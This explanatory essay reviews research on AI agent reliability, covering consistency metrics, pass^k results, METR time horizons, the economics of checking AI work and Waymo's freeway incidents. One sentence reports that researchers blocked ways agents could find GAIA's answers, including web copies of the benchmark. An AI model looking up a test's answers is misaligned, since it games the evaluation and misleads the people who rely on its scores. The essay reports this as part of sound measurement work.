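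The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% shouldn't get a high score.

### What the study found

The preprint tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the final version, published at the ICML machine-learning conference, tested 15. The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the study used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

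Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each task, made its tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the format of the data it received. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Accuracy rose steadily over two years of model releases, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled faulty tools and altered data well, but some were still sensitive to rewording, especially on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA, so newer models' confidence there matched their overall success rate more closely but was no better at separating the questions they got right from those they got wrong.

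Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the study's results online. In late November 2026, the newest models it listed were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It listed none from the second half of the year, so the study has no data on the current leading models.

The final version also corrected the formula for outcome consistency, which in the preprint gave a score of 0 to every task on which the five runs differed at all in outcome. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Because of the mistake, those figures are the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. They are lower than the 83% that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data, although METR's suite has many tasks that are far too easy or too hard for a given AI.

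With the corrected formula, the tracker's scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. As with METR's six runs per task, using only five runs per task makes agents look slightly more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2. Adjusting for this lowers the range to about 0.44 to 0.84, which means two runs of the same task would have the same outcome between 72% and 92% of the time.

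The researchers also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including through copies of the benchmark on the web. They kept their main conclusion after these changes. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

### How closely the scores follow accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability metrics to be independent of accuracy, so that a more accurate agent would not automatically count as more reliable. A reviewer on PREreview, a preprint review site, asked whether the metrics were also independent of one another and suggested checking for correlations.

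| Measure | Least reliable agent | Most reliable agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% | 58 points |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.18 |

More than three quarters of the difference in overall reliability comes from predictability, and the Brier score, where higher is better here, depends heavily on accuracy. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on every task. If its accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6%, its Brier score rises from 0.32 to 0.79, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish the tasks it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.

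Robustness, by contrast, had almost no room to grow, because even the least reliable agent scored 0.92. It makes up a third of the overall score, and any average that includes it rises more slowly when agents improve in other ways. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that tool faults and altered formats had become too easy for most models, and suggest harder tests.

Consistency also depends on accuracy, because an agent that nearly always fails is very consistent. In the tracker's results for GAIA, the most accurate agent (79.2%) and the least accurate (12.9%) both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. An agent with 12.9% accuracy can't have a consistency below 0.55, whereas one with 50% accuracy can have a consistency of 0. As an agent improves from very poor to middling, its consistency will therefore tend to fall before it rises.

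This also weakens the study's finding that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs vary more. That may be true, but small models also fail more often, and a model that fails a task every time is scored as consistent.

Even discrimination may partly reflect accuracy. A weak agent fails many tasks that are obviously beyond it, and it can easily report low confidence on those. Once it can do them, its remaining failures may be harder to notice. Whatever the cause, low discrimination is a problem for users. The most accurate agent on GAIA had a discrimination score of 0.57, so its confidence was of very little use in deciding which answers to check.

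### Comparing the speed of two scores

The 58-point difference in accuracy and the 0.18 difference in reliability aren't directly comparable, because a point of one isn't equivalent to a point of the other. They are closer in size if we compare how far each agent falls short of a perfect score. The most reliable agent's failure rate is 70% lower than the least reliable agent's, and its shortfall in reliability is 58% lower.

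On τ-bench, accuracy and reliability improved at even more similar rates between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Accuracy rose from 60.3% to 79.5%, which cut the failure rate by 48%. Reliability rose from 0.81 to 0.89, which cut the gap to a perfect score of 1 by 42%. With only 26 tasks, GPT-5.5's accuracy is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so this is no evidence that accuracy and reliability improved at different speeds.

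Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan seem to favor this kind of scale. In their blog post, they note that a straight-line projection would put agents at 100% reliability in three years, but they reject it because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. If so, progress in reliability should be measured by the share of the remaining shortfall that it removes, and it seems fair to measure accuracy the same way.

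The GAIA result doesn't depend on the choice of scale, because a score that hasn't risen is flat on every scale. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of GAIA questions correctly, but its overall consistency was only 0.61, compared with 0.84 on τ-bench. It's unclear how well one benchmark of open-ended web research represents the other tasks agents do. The study also ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and a different one could change the results.

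### How METR's trends can still be parallel

METR's 50% and 80% horizons grew at similar speeds until 2025. This is compatible with the claim that reliability lags, because METR's success curve averages over tasks, while outcome consistency compares repeated runs of the same task, so either can change without the other.

Suppose an AI's 50% horizon grows from one hour to four while the slope of its success curve stays at 0.86. Its 80% horizon also quadruples, from 12 minutes to 48, and its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 77%. Suppose also that, at the start, it always succeeded on half of the one-hour tasks and always failed on the rest. It could have reached 77% in at least two ways.

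| One-hour tasks | At the start | It now always succeeds on 77% of tasks | It still always succeeds on half, and now succeeds about 53% of the time on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt success | 50% | 77% | 77% |
| At least one success in five | 50% | 77% | 99% |
| Five successes in five | 50% | 77% | 52% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

METR would report the same horizons in both cases. In the last column, peak ability has almost doubled, while the share of tasks someone could rely on the AI to do five times in a row has hardly changed. Parallel horizons therefore don't show that agents have become more consistent, and METR's trends could be right even if consistency had fallen. Splitting METR's repeated runs by model release date could show which pattern is closer to reality.

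The Princeton scores also depend on whether an AI detects its own failures and whether it can handle a reworded request, which METR's horizons don't reflect.

### Repeated attempts by current models

Accuracy is a poor measure of peak ability because an agent's average success rate also depends on how reliably it completes tasks it is capable of. A more direct test is to compare pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) with pass^k (success in all k).

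Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024). They argued that pass@k suits programming, where tests can pick out a correct attempt, but customer service requires the agent to follow the rules every time. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, their estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = (number of ways to choose k of the c successes) / (number of ways to choose k of the n runs)

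With four successes in five runs, four of the ten possible groups of three contain no failure, so the estimated pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed success rate would give 51%, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average. The benchmark averages the pass^3 estimates over all tasks.

The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time remains large on newer versions of τ-bench. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model completed 81.6% of retail tasks on the successor, τ²-bench, in a single attempt. Its pass^4, the rate of success in all four of four attempts, was 56.1%.

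The strongest recent models do better, but the gap hasn't closed. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran 11 models eight times on each of its auditing tasks. The last column divides pass^8 by the single-attempt success rate, following a measure *SEATauBench* (2026) uses to separate consistency from accuracy.

| Model | One attempt | All eight attempts | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 64% |
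| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | 64% |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are equally accurate, but GLM-5.2 completed about a sixth of the tasks every time, while Kimi K3 completed almost none every time. Gemini 3.8 Flash was much less accurate than GPT-6 Astra but had a higher pass^8. These results are good evidence for Rabanser and colleagues' argument, against critics who consider reliability redundant, that consistency provides separate information at the accuracy levels of real agents, even though a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent.

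Opus 5.5 succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 87% of the tasks, almost twice its pass^8. Other benchmarks show similar gaps. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks in real products, Kimi K3 completed 88% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 59% all three times. Claude Opus 5 had the best pass^3 in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), at 78.8%, though that study had only 17 tasks.

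These gaps show that agents are inconsistent today, but finding out whether reliability improves more slowly requires giving successive models the same test. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) comes close, with 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from late 2025, succeeded in 46% of single attempts and had a pass^20 of 12%. The much newer GPT-6 Astra scored 58% and 47%, so single-attempt success rose by 12 points and pass^20 by 35. GPT-5.6 Sol, released between the two, had a pass^20 of 22%, nearly double that of GPT-5.2, although its pass@20 was only two points higher, at 87%.

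On this benchmark, reliability improved faster than either accuracy or peak ability, partly because of how they are measured. Pass@20 had little room left to rise, while pass^20 magnifies small improvements. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 95% to 99%, its pass^20 rises from 36% to 82%. The benchmark estimates pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, which gives a slight overestimate. GPT-5.2 actually succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks, or 9%.

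The same company's models rank differently on the auditing benchmark, where GPT-6 Astra was no more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly less consistent. Anyone who saw only one of these benchmarks would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. This is the best reason not to generalise from GAIA and τ-bench.

When models have similar peak ability, reliability can account for most of the difference between them. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) cites results from another test, APIFlow-Bench, on which models' scores spanned 44 points when all five attempts had to succeed, but only 7 points when one success in five was enough. Progress on a benchmark like that would largely be progress in reliability.

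Consistency also depends on test conditions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared the share of tasks that models completed in all four attempts with the share they completed at least once. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap was 9 percentage points on the baseline tasks and 27 on a "compound" version of them. An agent that performs consistently under good conditions may therefore be much less consistent in a more complicated environment.

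### Effects of training and model size

Some kinds of training improve reliability but lower peak ability. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so the model learns to use its best approach more often. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, pass@1 usually rises as a result. Pass@k can fall, however, because the model stops trying unlikely approaches that occasionally work. The guide calls this sharpening.

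Leading developers train their models heavily in this way, which is a reason to expect single-attempt success to catch up with what models can already do occasionally. But a model can also learn to solve tasks it never solved before, and those new abilities may be unreliable at first. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes only the current model and does not limit its performance after training.

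Larger models seem to become steadier on easy questions and possibly less steady on the hardest ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated systematic errors, which a model repeats, from random ones, which change between attempts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into bias, the systematic part, and variance, the random part. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error. They took at least 30 samples per question in most experiments. To study the effect of model size, they used Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters. As the models grew, total error fell on all kinds of question. The random share fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, although they describe the rise as noisy.

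The random share of a model's error can rise without any increase in random error. If a model's error falls from 40% to 20% while the random share goes from a quarter to a half, random error stays at 10 points and only the systematic part shrinks. The share can also rise because a model is improving. In the coding experiments, the researchers scored each test that a program had to pass. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so the random share is p. A model that goes from never passing the test to passing it half the time becomes more "incoherent" by this measure, even though it has improved. The experiments on size used a different formula, but a similar effect may explain some of the trend on hard questions.

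Their finding about long reasoning is stronger. They divided each model's answers to the same question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Errors were considerably more random in the group with more reasoning, even though accuracy was similar. Averaging over several attempts made the errors less random, as did giving models a larger budget for reasoning. The frontier models they tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, so it is unclear whether current models behave the same way.

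The results by difficulty suggest that as AI improves, models often go from never completing a task to completing it sometimes, then nearly always. Rabanser and colleagues looked for this unreliable middle stage on GAIA. They expected agents to be least consistent on questions of medium difficulty, but each model's consistency either rose or fell steadily from easy to hard questions. That still fits the pattern if most of the questions are within reach of the strong models and beyond the weak ones. Strong models would then become less consistent on harder questions because they fail some attempts, while weak models would become more consistent because they fail nearly all of them.

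If tasks do pass through such a stage, newly acquired abilities will always look unreliable, however good AI becomes. Reliability will still improve as fast as peak ability, after a constant delay, if models take about the same time to go from occasional to dependable success on each new kind of task. It will fall further behind only if that delay gets longer.

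## What success rate makes it worth giving a task to an AI?

The success rate that makes an AI worth using depends on how much harm a failure does and whether someone catches it in time. An AI that succeeds a quarter of the time can be worth using, while one that succeeds 94% of the time can do more harm than good, so no single success threshold marks the point at which AI can take over a kind of work.

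### The break-even success rate

Suppose a person would do a task for H dollars, an attempt by an AI costs a, and checking the result costs v. The check catches a share c of the AI's failures, and a person then redoes those tasks for H. Each failure that gets past the check costs L. If the AI succeeds with probability p, giving it the task costs on average:

cost with AI = a + v + (1 − p) × (cH + (1 − c)L)

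The AI is cheaper than the person when this total is less than H, which means p has to exceed:

break-even success rate = 1 − (H − a − v) / (cH + (1 − c)L)

The numerator is what the firm saves when the AI succeeds, and the denominator is the average extra cost when it fails. The three calculations below use the same task, for which a person costs $100, an AI attempt costs $5, and any failure that nobody catches causes a $2,000 loss.

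| Arrangement | Cost of check | Average extra cost of a failure | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check catches every failure | $20 | $100 | 25% |
| Check catches 80% of failures | $20 | $480 | 84% |
| No check | $0 | $2,000 | 95% |

Cheaper AI hardly changes the last row. Even if the attempt were free, the break-even rate without a check would fall only from 95.25% to 95%. Better checking matters much more. If the $20 check caught 95% of failures instead of 80%, the break-even rate would fall from 84% to 62%. But if checking costs almost as much as doing the work, using an AI and checking its output saves no money, even if the AI never fails.

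The formula assumes that the person always succeeds. If people fail at 5% of these tasks and nobody checks their work, a human attempt costs $200 once failures are counted, and the break-even rates fall to 69% with the imperfect check and 90% with none. If people always succeed but the checker also rejects 10% of the AI's correct results, the break-even rate with the imperfect check rises from 84% to 86%.

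Even when an AI costs less than a person, checking its work can save money. At 96% success, the AI costs $85 without a check and $44 with the imperfect check. The check saves money until the AI succeeds about 98.7% of the time. In this example, the cheapest choice is a person below 84% success, an AI with a check from 84% to 98.7%, and an AI alone above that.

This helps explain why METR thinks AI needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth using on tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. If nobody checks the work, the break-even rate for the $100 task reaches 98% when a failure costs $4,750, and 99% when it costs $9,500. A mistake in an hour's work on a payroll system or a live database could easily cost that much.

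The break-even rate also determines which time horizon matters to a firm. If all costs grow in proportion to task length, the break-even rate is the same at every length, and the longest task worth giving to the AI is as long as the AI's time horizon at that rate. For an AI with a 12-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 0.86, that length is 43 hours with the perfect check, 1 hour 41 minutes with the imperfect one and 22 minutes with none. Forty-three hours is longer than any task in METR's January suite, and the 22-minute figure depends on the poorly measured top of the success curve. Success rates on a firm's own tasks may also be lower than on METR's.

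### Why doubling a horizon does not double automation

The next table shows how the results for one-hour tasks change as an AI's 50% horizon grows, with the same costs and the slope fixed at 0.86. The last three columns give the saving per task compared with a person.

| 50% horizon | Success on one-hour tasks | Perfect check | Check catches 80% | No check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | $25 | none | none |
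| 2 hours | 64% | $39 | none | none |
| 4 hours | 77% | $52 | none | none |
| 8 hours | 86% | $61 | $6 | none |
| 16 hours | 92% | $67 | $35 | none |
| 32 hours | 95% | $70 | $52 | none |
| 64 hours | 97% | $72 | $62 | $41 |

Each doubling is the same amount of progress on METR's chart, but its value depends on how well a firm can check the AI's work. With a perfect check, the AI is useful from the start and the last doubling adds only $2 per task. Without a check, five doublings in a row save nothing, and then the sixth saves $41. A firm that can't check the work could see no benefit from years of rapid progress, then a large benefit within months.

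The real relationship is probably more complicated, because the remaining failures may take more work to fix as the AI improves, as METR expects. METR says that to turn a horizon into an estimate of how much faster people work, researchers would need to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for results, checking them and doing parts of the work by hand.

### When it helps to try again

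With a perfect check, another attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 25%, since it costs $25 and saves $100 if it succeeds. If attempts are independent, the same rule applies to every attempt. An AI with a 50% success rate then costs an average of $50 per task if the firm keeps trying until it succeeds, compared with $75 if a person takes over after one failure. Retries don't lower the break-even rate, because below 25% even the first attempt costs more than it saves on average.

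Retries waste money when the same tasks always fail. Suppose an AI always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the others, and the firm allows three attempts before calling in a person. Half of the tasks cost $25 and half cost $175, for an average of $100, which is the same as giving every task to a person. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of tasks near its 50% horizon. For an AI like that, a second attempt after a failure has roughly a one in six chance of working. The attempt costs $25 and saves about $17 on average, so the firm should hand the task to a person after the first failure.

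An imperfect check also makes retrying riskier, because each new attempt may produce a failure that the check misses. If an AI succeeds on 50% of attempts and the check catches 80% of failures, letting it try once and having a human redo rejected work leaves undetected failures in 10% of tasks. Having the AI retry until a result passes the check raises that to 17%.

*The Half-Life Tax*, an online calculator, assumes that the AI retries a task until it succeeds and that each attempt is independent. By default, an AI with a 5-hour 50% horizon costs $17.60 per hour of human work, the person costs $150 an hour, and nobody spends time on review. The AI then breaks even at a success rate of about 12%. With the constant failure rate that Ord originally proposed, its success rate falls to that level on tasks of about 15.5 hours. With a Weibull curve of shape 0.7, where the failure rate declines with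 task length, this happens at 25 hours.

Adding human review changes the answer more than the choice of curve does. If reviewing each attempt takes 15% as long as doing the task, the limits fall to about 9.5 and 12.5 hours. The calculator also gives very high costs for very long tasks. Under a constant failure rate, a 40-hour task would take 256 attempts on average and cost 30 times as much as a person. No firm would pay that, since it could give up after the first few failures, so the calculator is better at finding where AI stops being worthwhile than at estimating what a firm would lose beyond that point.

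### Who pays for the failures

The person deciding whether to check an AI's work often doesn't bear all the consequences of a failure. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to use an AI and how carefully to check its work. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. When the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task and may also fail.

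In the paper's main example, the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. Using the AI without checking its work lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. But a worker who catches more than 38% of the AI's errors succeeds more often with the AI than alone.

Huang and colleagues find that workers switch abruptly between doing a task themselves, using the AI and checking its work, and using the AI without checking. A tiny difference in checking skill can be enough to cause a switch. The abruptness doesn't depend on the exact formulas, because if one task of a certain kind is worth giving to the AI, so are all the others of that kind.

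But workers and employers weigh failures differently. In the example, the worker loses 6 units from a failure and the employer loses 12, so some workers rationally check less than the employer wants. A better AI can then make their work worse, because they rely on it more. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) derives a similar result from a different model, in which productivity drops as soon as the AI's reliability passes a certain level. Both results are theoretical, so they show that this could happen but not how often it does.

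The same thing can happen between a firm and its customers. In the $100 example, suppose the firm pays only $500 of the $2,000 loss from an undetected failure and its customers pay the rest. At 94% success, the firm spends $35 per task without a check and $36 with a check that catches 80% of failures, so it skips the check. When the customers' losses are included, the unchecked AI costs $125 per task, more than the person, while the checked AI would cost $54.

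In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this problem to grow. They argue that the cost of automating work falls quickly as computing improves, while the cost of verifying it falls slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. This gives firms a growing incentive to use AI without checking its work, and outsiders bear much of the risk. They warn that using another AI to check the work may give false confidence, because both can miss the same errors.

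Cheaper AI alone doesn't justify dropping a check, because an attempt costs the same whether or not someone checks it. The lower price matters most where a proper check would cost nearly as much as the work, which leaves a choice between an unchecked AI and a person. Catalini and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for long or specialised work that takes an expert to judge, and weak for work that a program can test cheaply.

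### Chains of tasks

Reliability is worth more when one bad step ruins the whole product. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993 and named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, the quality of the product is the quality of every step multiplied together, so good work on one step can't make up for bad work on another. Imas illustrates this in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* with a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe.

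The table assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that nobody checks the work between them.

| Steps | Product success at 95% per step | Product success at 99% per step | Rate per step needed for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 99.9% |

Raising each step's success rate from 95% to 99% gives 4% more usable products when a process has one step, 51% more when it has ten, and nearly eight times as many when it has fifty. An improvement that hardly matters for a single task can therefore determine whether an AI can run a whole process alone.

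An unreliable AI can also be worth using if it does several steps in a row and a person checks only the last result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a fixed sequence of steps, some of which a firm can chain together in this way. The chance that a whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each step, and the AI repeats the chain until it succeeds. The model assumes that the check is perfect, that attempts are independent, and that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its final step.

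In one example, a job has three steps. A person needs 25 units of time for the first, 6 for the second and 8 for the third, and the AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If each step is considered separately, only the third is worth giving to the AI, and the job takes 35.4 units of human time. If the AI instead does all three steps, repeating them until the final result passes a person's 4-unit check, the job takes an average of 15.6 units of human time, even though a full run succeeds 26% of the time. Letting the AI do the step it usually fails saves time because a person never has to stop and do it.

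That saving of more than half depends on the retries being independent. If the AI always failed on the same jobs, the firm would do best to try once and then return to the old arrangement. The average would then be about 30 units, a saving of only 14%. Repeated runs of the same task often give the same result, so the real saving is probably closer to 14%.

Demirer and colleagues also find that steady improvements in AI have uneven effects. While a firm's workflow stays the same, each improvement saves less than the one before. At certain levels of quality, it becomes cheaper to let the AI do a longer chain of steps, and the gains from further improvement jump. These levels differ between workflows, so there is no reason to expect a jump across all of them when AI passes a particular success threshold.

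Their data on AI use fit some of these predictions. Steps done by AI tend to be next to each other, and AI is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the neighbouring ones. AI use is lower in workflows where the steps suited to it are scattered than in those where they are grouped. This supports the idea that firms hand over runs of steps, but it doesn't test the assumptions about success rates and retries.

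Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, also multiply the quality of tasks together, but they let workers shift time between tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. This can raise the worker's income as long as some tasks remain, because the quality of those tasks now limits the value of everything else. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of a job's exposure to AI overstate how many workers AI will displace, because they add up the risk to each task separately.

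In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the whole economy and assume that tasks complement one another so strongly that the scarcest one limits total output. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 in a preliminary version of their model. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060. In both cases, the tasks that people still do hold growth back.

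The model's "weak links" are tasks that machines do slowly or not at all, not tasks that they sometimes get wrong. The model therefore has no success threshold, and its dates aren't forecasts of when AI will become reliable enough. It still suggests that success rates on the hardest remaining tasks matter more than the average. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harm, since a person misusing AI needs to break only one link.

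### Driverless cars

No one checks a driverless car's decisions before they take effect, and a mistake can kill someone. Its safety is therefore usually judged by comparing its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's robotaxis and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). On a five-mile trip, that is a success rate of about 99.9994% for Waymo and 99.998% for people, so thresholds of 80% or even 99% are too low to be useful for driving.

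Progress in this field seems to be slower than in software. Using 2025 data, METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's driving system had been doubling about every 20 months. At that pace, it would take five and a half years to grow tenfold, while the software horizons discussed earlier have recently grown that much in a year.

METR based the Tesla estimate on crowd-sourced reports of how far the cars travel before the driver takes over. It converted miles into time, assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and counted an hour without a takeover as success at a one-hour task. Drivers may use the system mainly where they expect it to work, and many takeovers would not have ended in a crash. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to compare them.

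The slow growth of Tesla's horizon shows that driving improved more slowly than software, but not that progress is slower at strict thresholds. METR calculated a 50% horizon for Tesla too, and it assumed a constant failure rate, which makes the horizons at all thresholds grow equally fast. Driving could have improved more slowly for any number of reasons, from the difficulty of the roads to the cost of collecting data.

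Waymo's record shows that a system can outperform people on average and still fail in a way that regulators won't accept. Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). But on November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame six days earlier, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

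Nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, so these failures would not appear in the injury figures. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective changes, and the state cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. This is a tail failure, a rare kind of case that the system keeps getting wrong while its average looks excellent. Waymo provides half a million rides a week, so even a problem that affects one ride in a million comes up about every two weeks.

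The suspension doesn't mean the injury figures are wrong, or that Waymo's cars were more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. Waymo based its comparison on human crash rates for surface streets, so it provides little evidence about freeway safety. The averages also vary by city. The Insurance Institute found crash rates 76% below those of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

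Matching people may not be enough. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. In the break-even formula, the public and regulators seem to give more weight to a machine's failure than to a person's. Reimer also notes that the software keeps changing, so miles driven by older versions are imperfect evidence about the current one.

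Most office work allows a much lower success rate than driving does, because someone can read a report or test a program before anyone relies on it. Slow progress in self-driving cars is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will be useful in offices. It is a better guide to how soon AI agents will be useful for making payments, deleting records or sending messages without review, since those actions can be as hard to undo as a driving mistake.

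Copies of the same AI can also repeat a mistake across thousands of offices, just as three Waymo cars drove into the same closure, whereas people tend to make different mistakes. A firm that estimates L from one isolated failure would then set its break-even rate too low. But a firm can keep an AI away from the cases it gets wrong and use it for the rest, just as California still let Waymo carry passengers on surface streets. To do that, the firm needs to know which cases the AI gets wrong, and it can't learn that from an average success rate.

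## Do results from real work match benchmark horizons at the same threshold?

At the same success threshold, AI agents complete much longer tasks on benchmarks than in real work. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them. An extrapolation from benchmarks implies that the same models should complete almost 90%. The gap in task length looks largest at the 80% threshold, but most of it remains at 50%.

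### Success rates inside OpenAI

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often coding agents completed research tasks without a person stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates.

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If the two kinds of task were equally long, METR's formula with a slope of 0.86 would give a horizon 17 times as long for monitoring as for writing this code.

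Nobody timed people on these tasks, and no fixed test decided whether an agent had succeeded. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes an earlier version of OpenAI's method. That version used an AI agent to classify outcomes, grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Leaving those tasks out could change the success rate a lot. If they made up a fifth of all tasks, a 46% success rate on the rest would be compatible with an overall rate anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the September and November figures may not be directly comparable.

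Counting only unaided successes is a strict standard. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one intervention. Researchers sometimes step in to rescue an agent that has gone wrong, but they might also do so to supply a missing fact or because the goal has changed. METR's agents get no help either, but they should need less because METR's tasks are self-contained.

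### Naam's argument

The futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a model released in the autumn of 2026. Naam's comparison has four steps:

1. Estimate the task length at which agents inside each company succeed 80% of the time. Naam's published ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.
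2. Estimate the 80% horizon that METR would find for the same models. Naam does this by converting their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into METR horizons.
3. Divide the second number by the first. The benchmark horizon is 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. With horizons from *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, the ratios are 111 and 114.
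4. Compare growth. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the extrapolated METR trend or *AI 2027* predicts, so the gap is widening.

Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. Naam concludes that forecasters should rely on data from real work now that some exist. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is also cautious. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says people remain involved even as some parts become automated.

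Naam also gives much larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, by comparing the internal horizons with an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable models on September 1. If the internal horizons are the same as before, the matched benchmark horizons are only about 6 to 7 hours, and the ratios grow about fourfold because Naam is no longer comparing each model with itself. The 26.7-hour estimate is far beyond what METR's January suite could measure. With the usual fivefold gap between thresholds, it implies a 50% horizon of about 134 hours, and METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

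The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore better evidence of a gap between benchmarks and real work.

### The same comparison at 50%

The choice of threshold affects Naam's ratio only if success falls at different speeds on benchmarks and in real work. In METR's formula, the relationship is:

ratio at p = ratio at 50% × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β_work − 1/β_benchmark)

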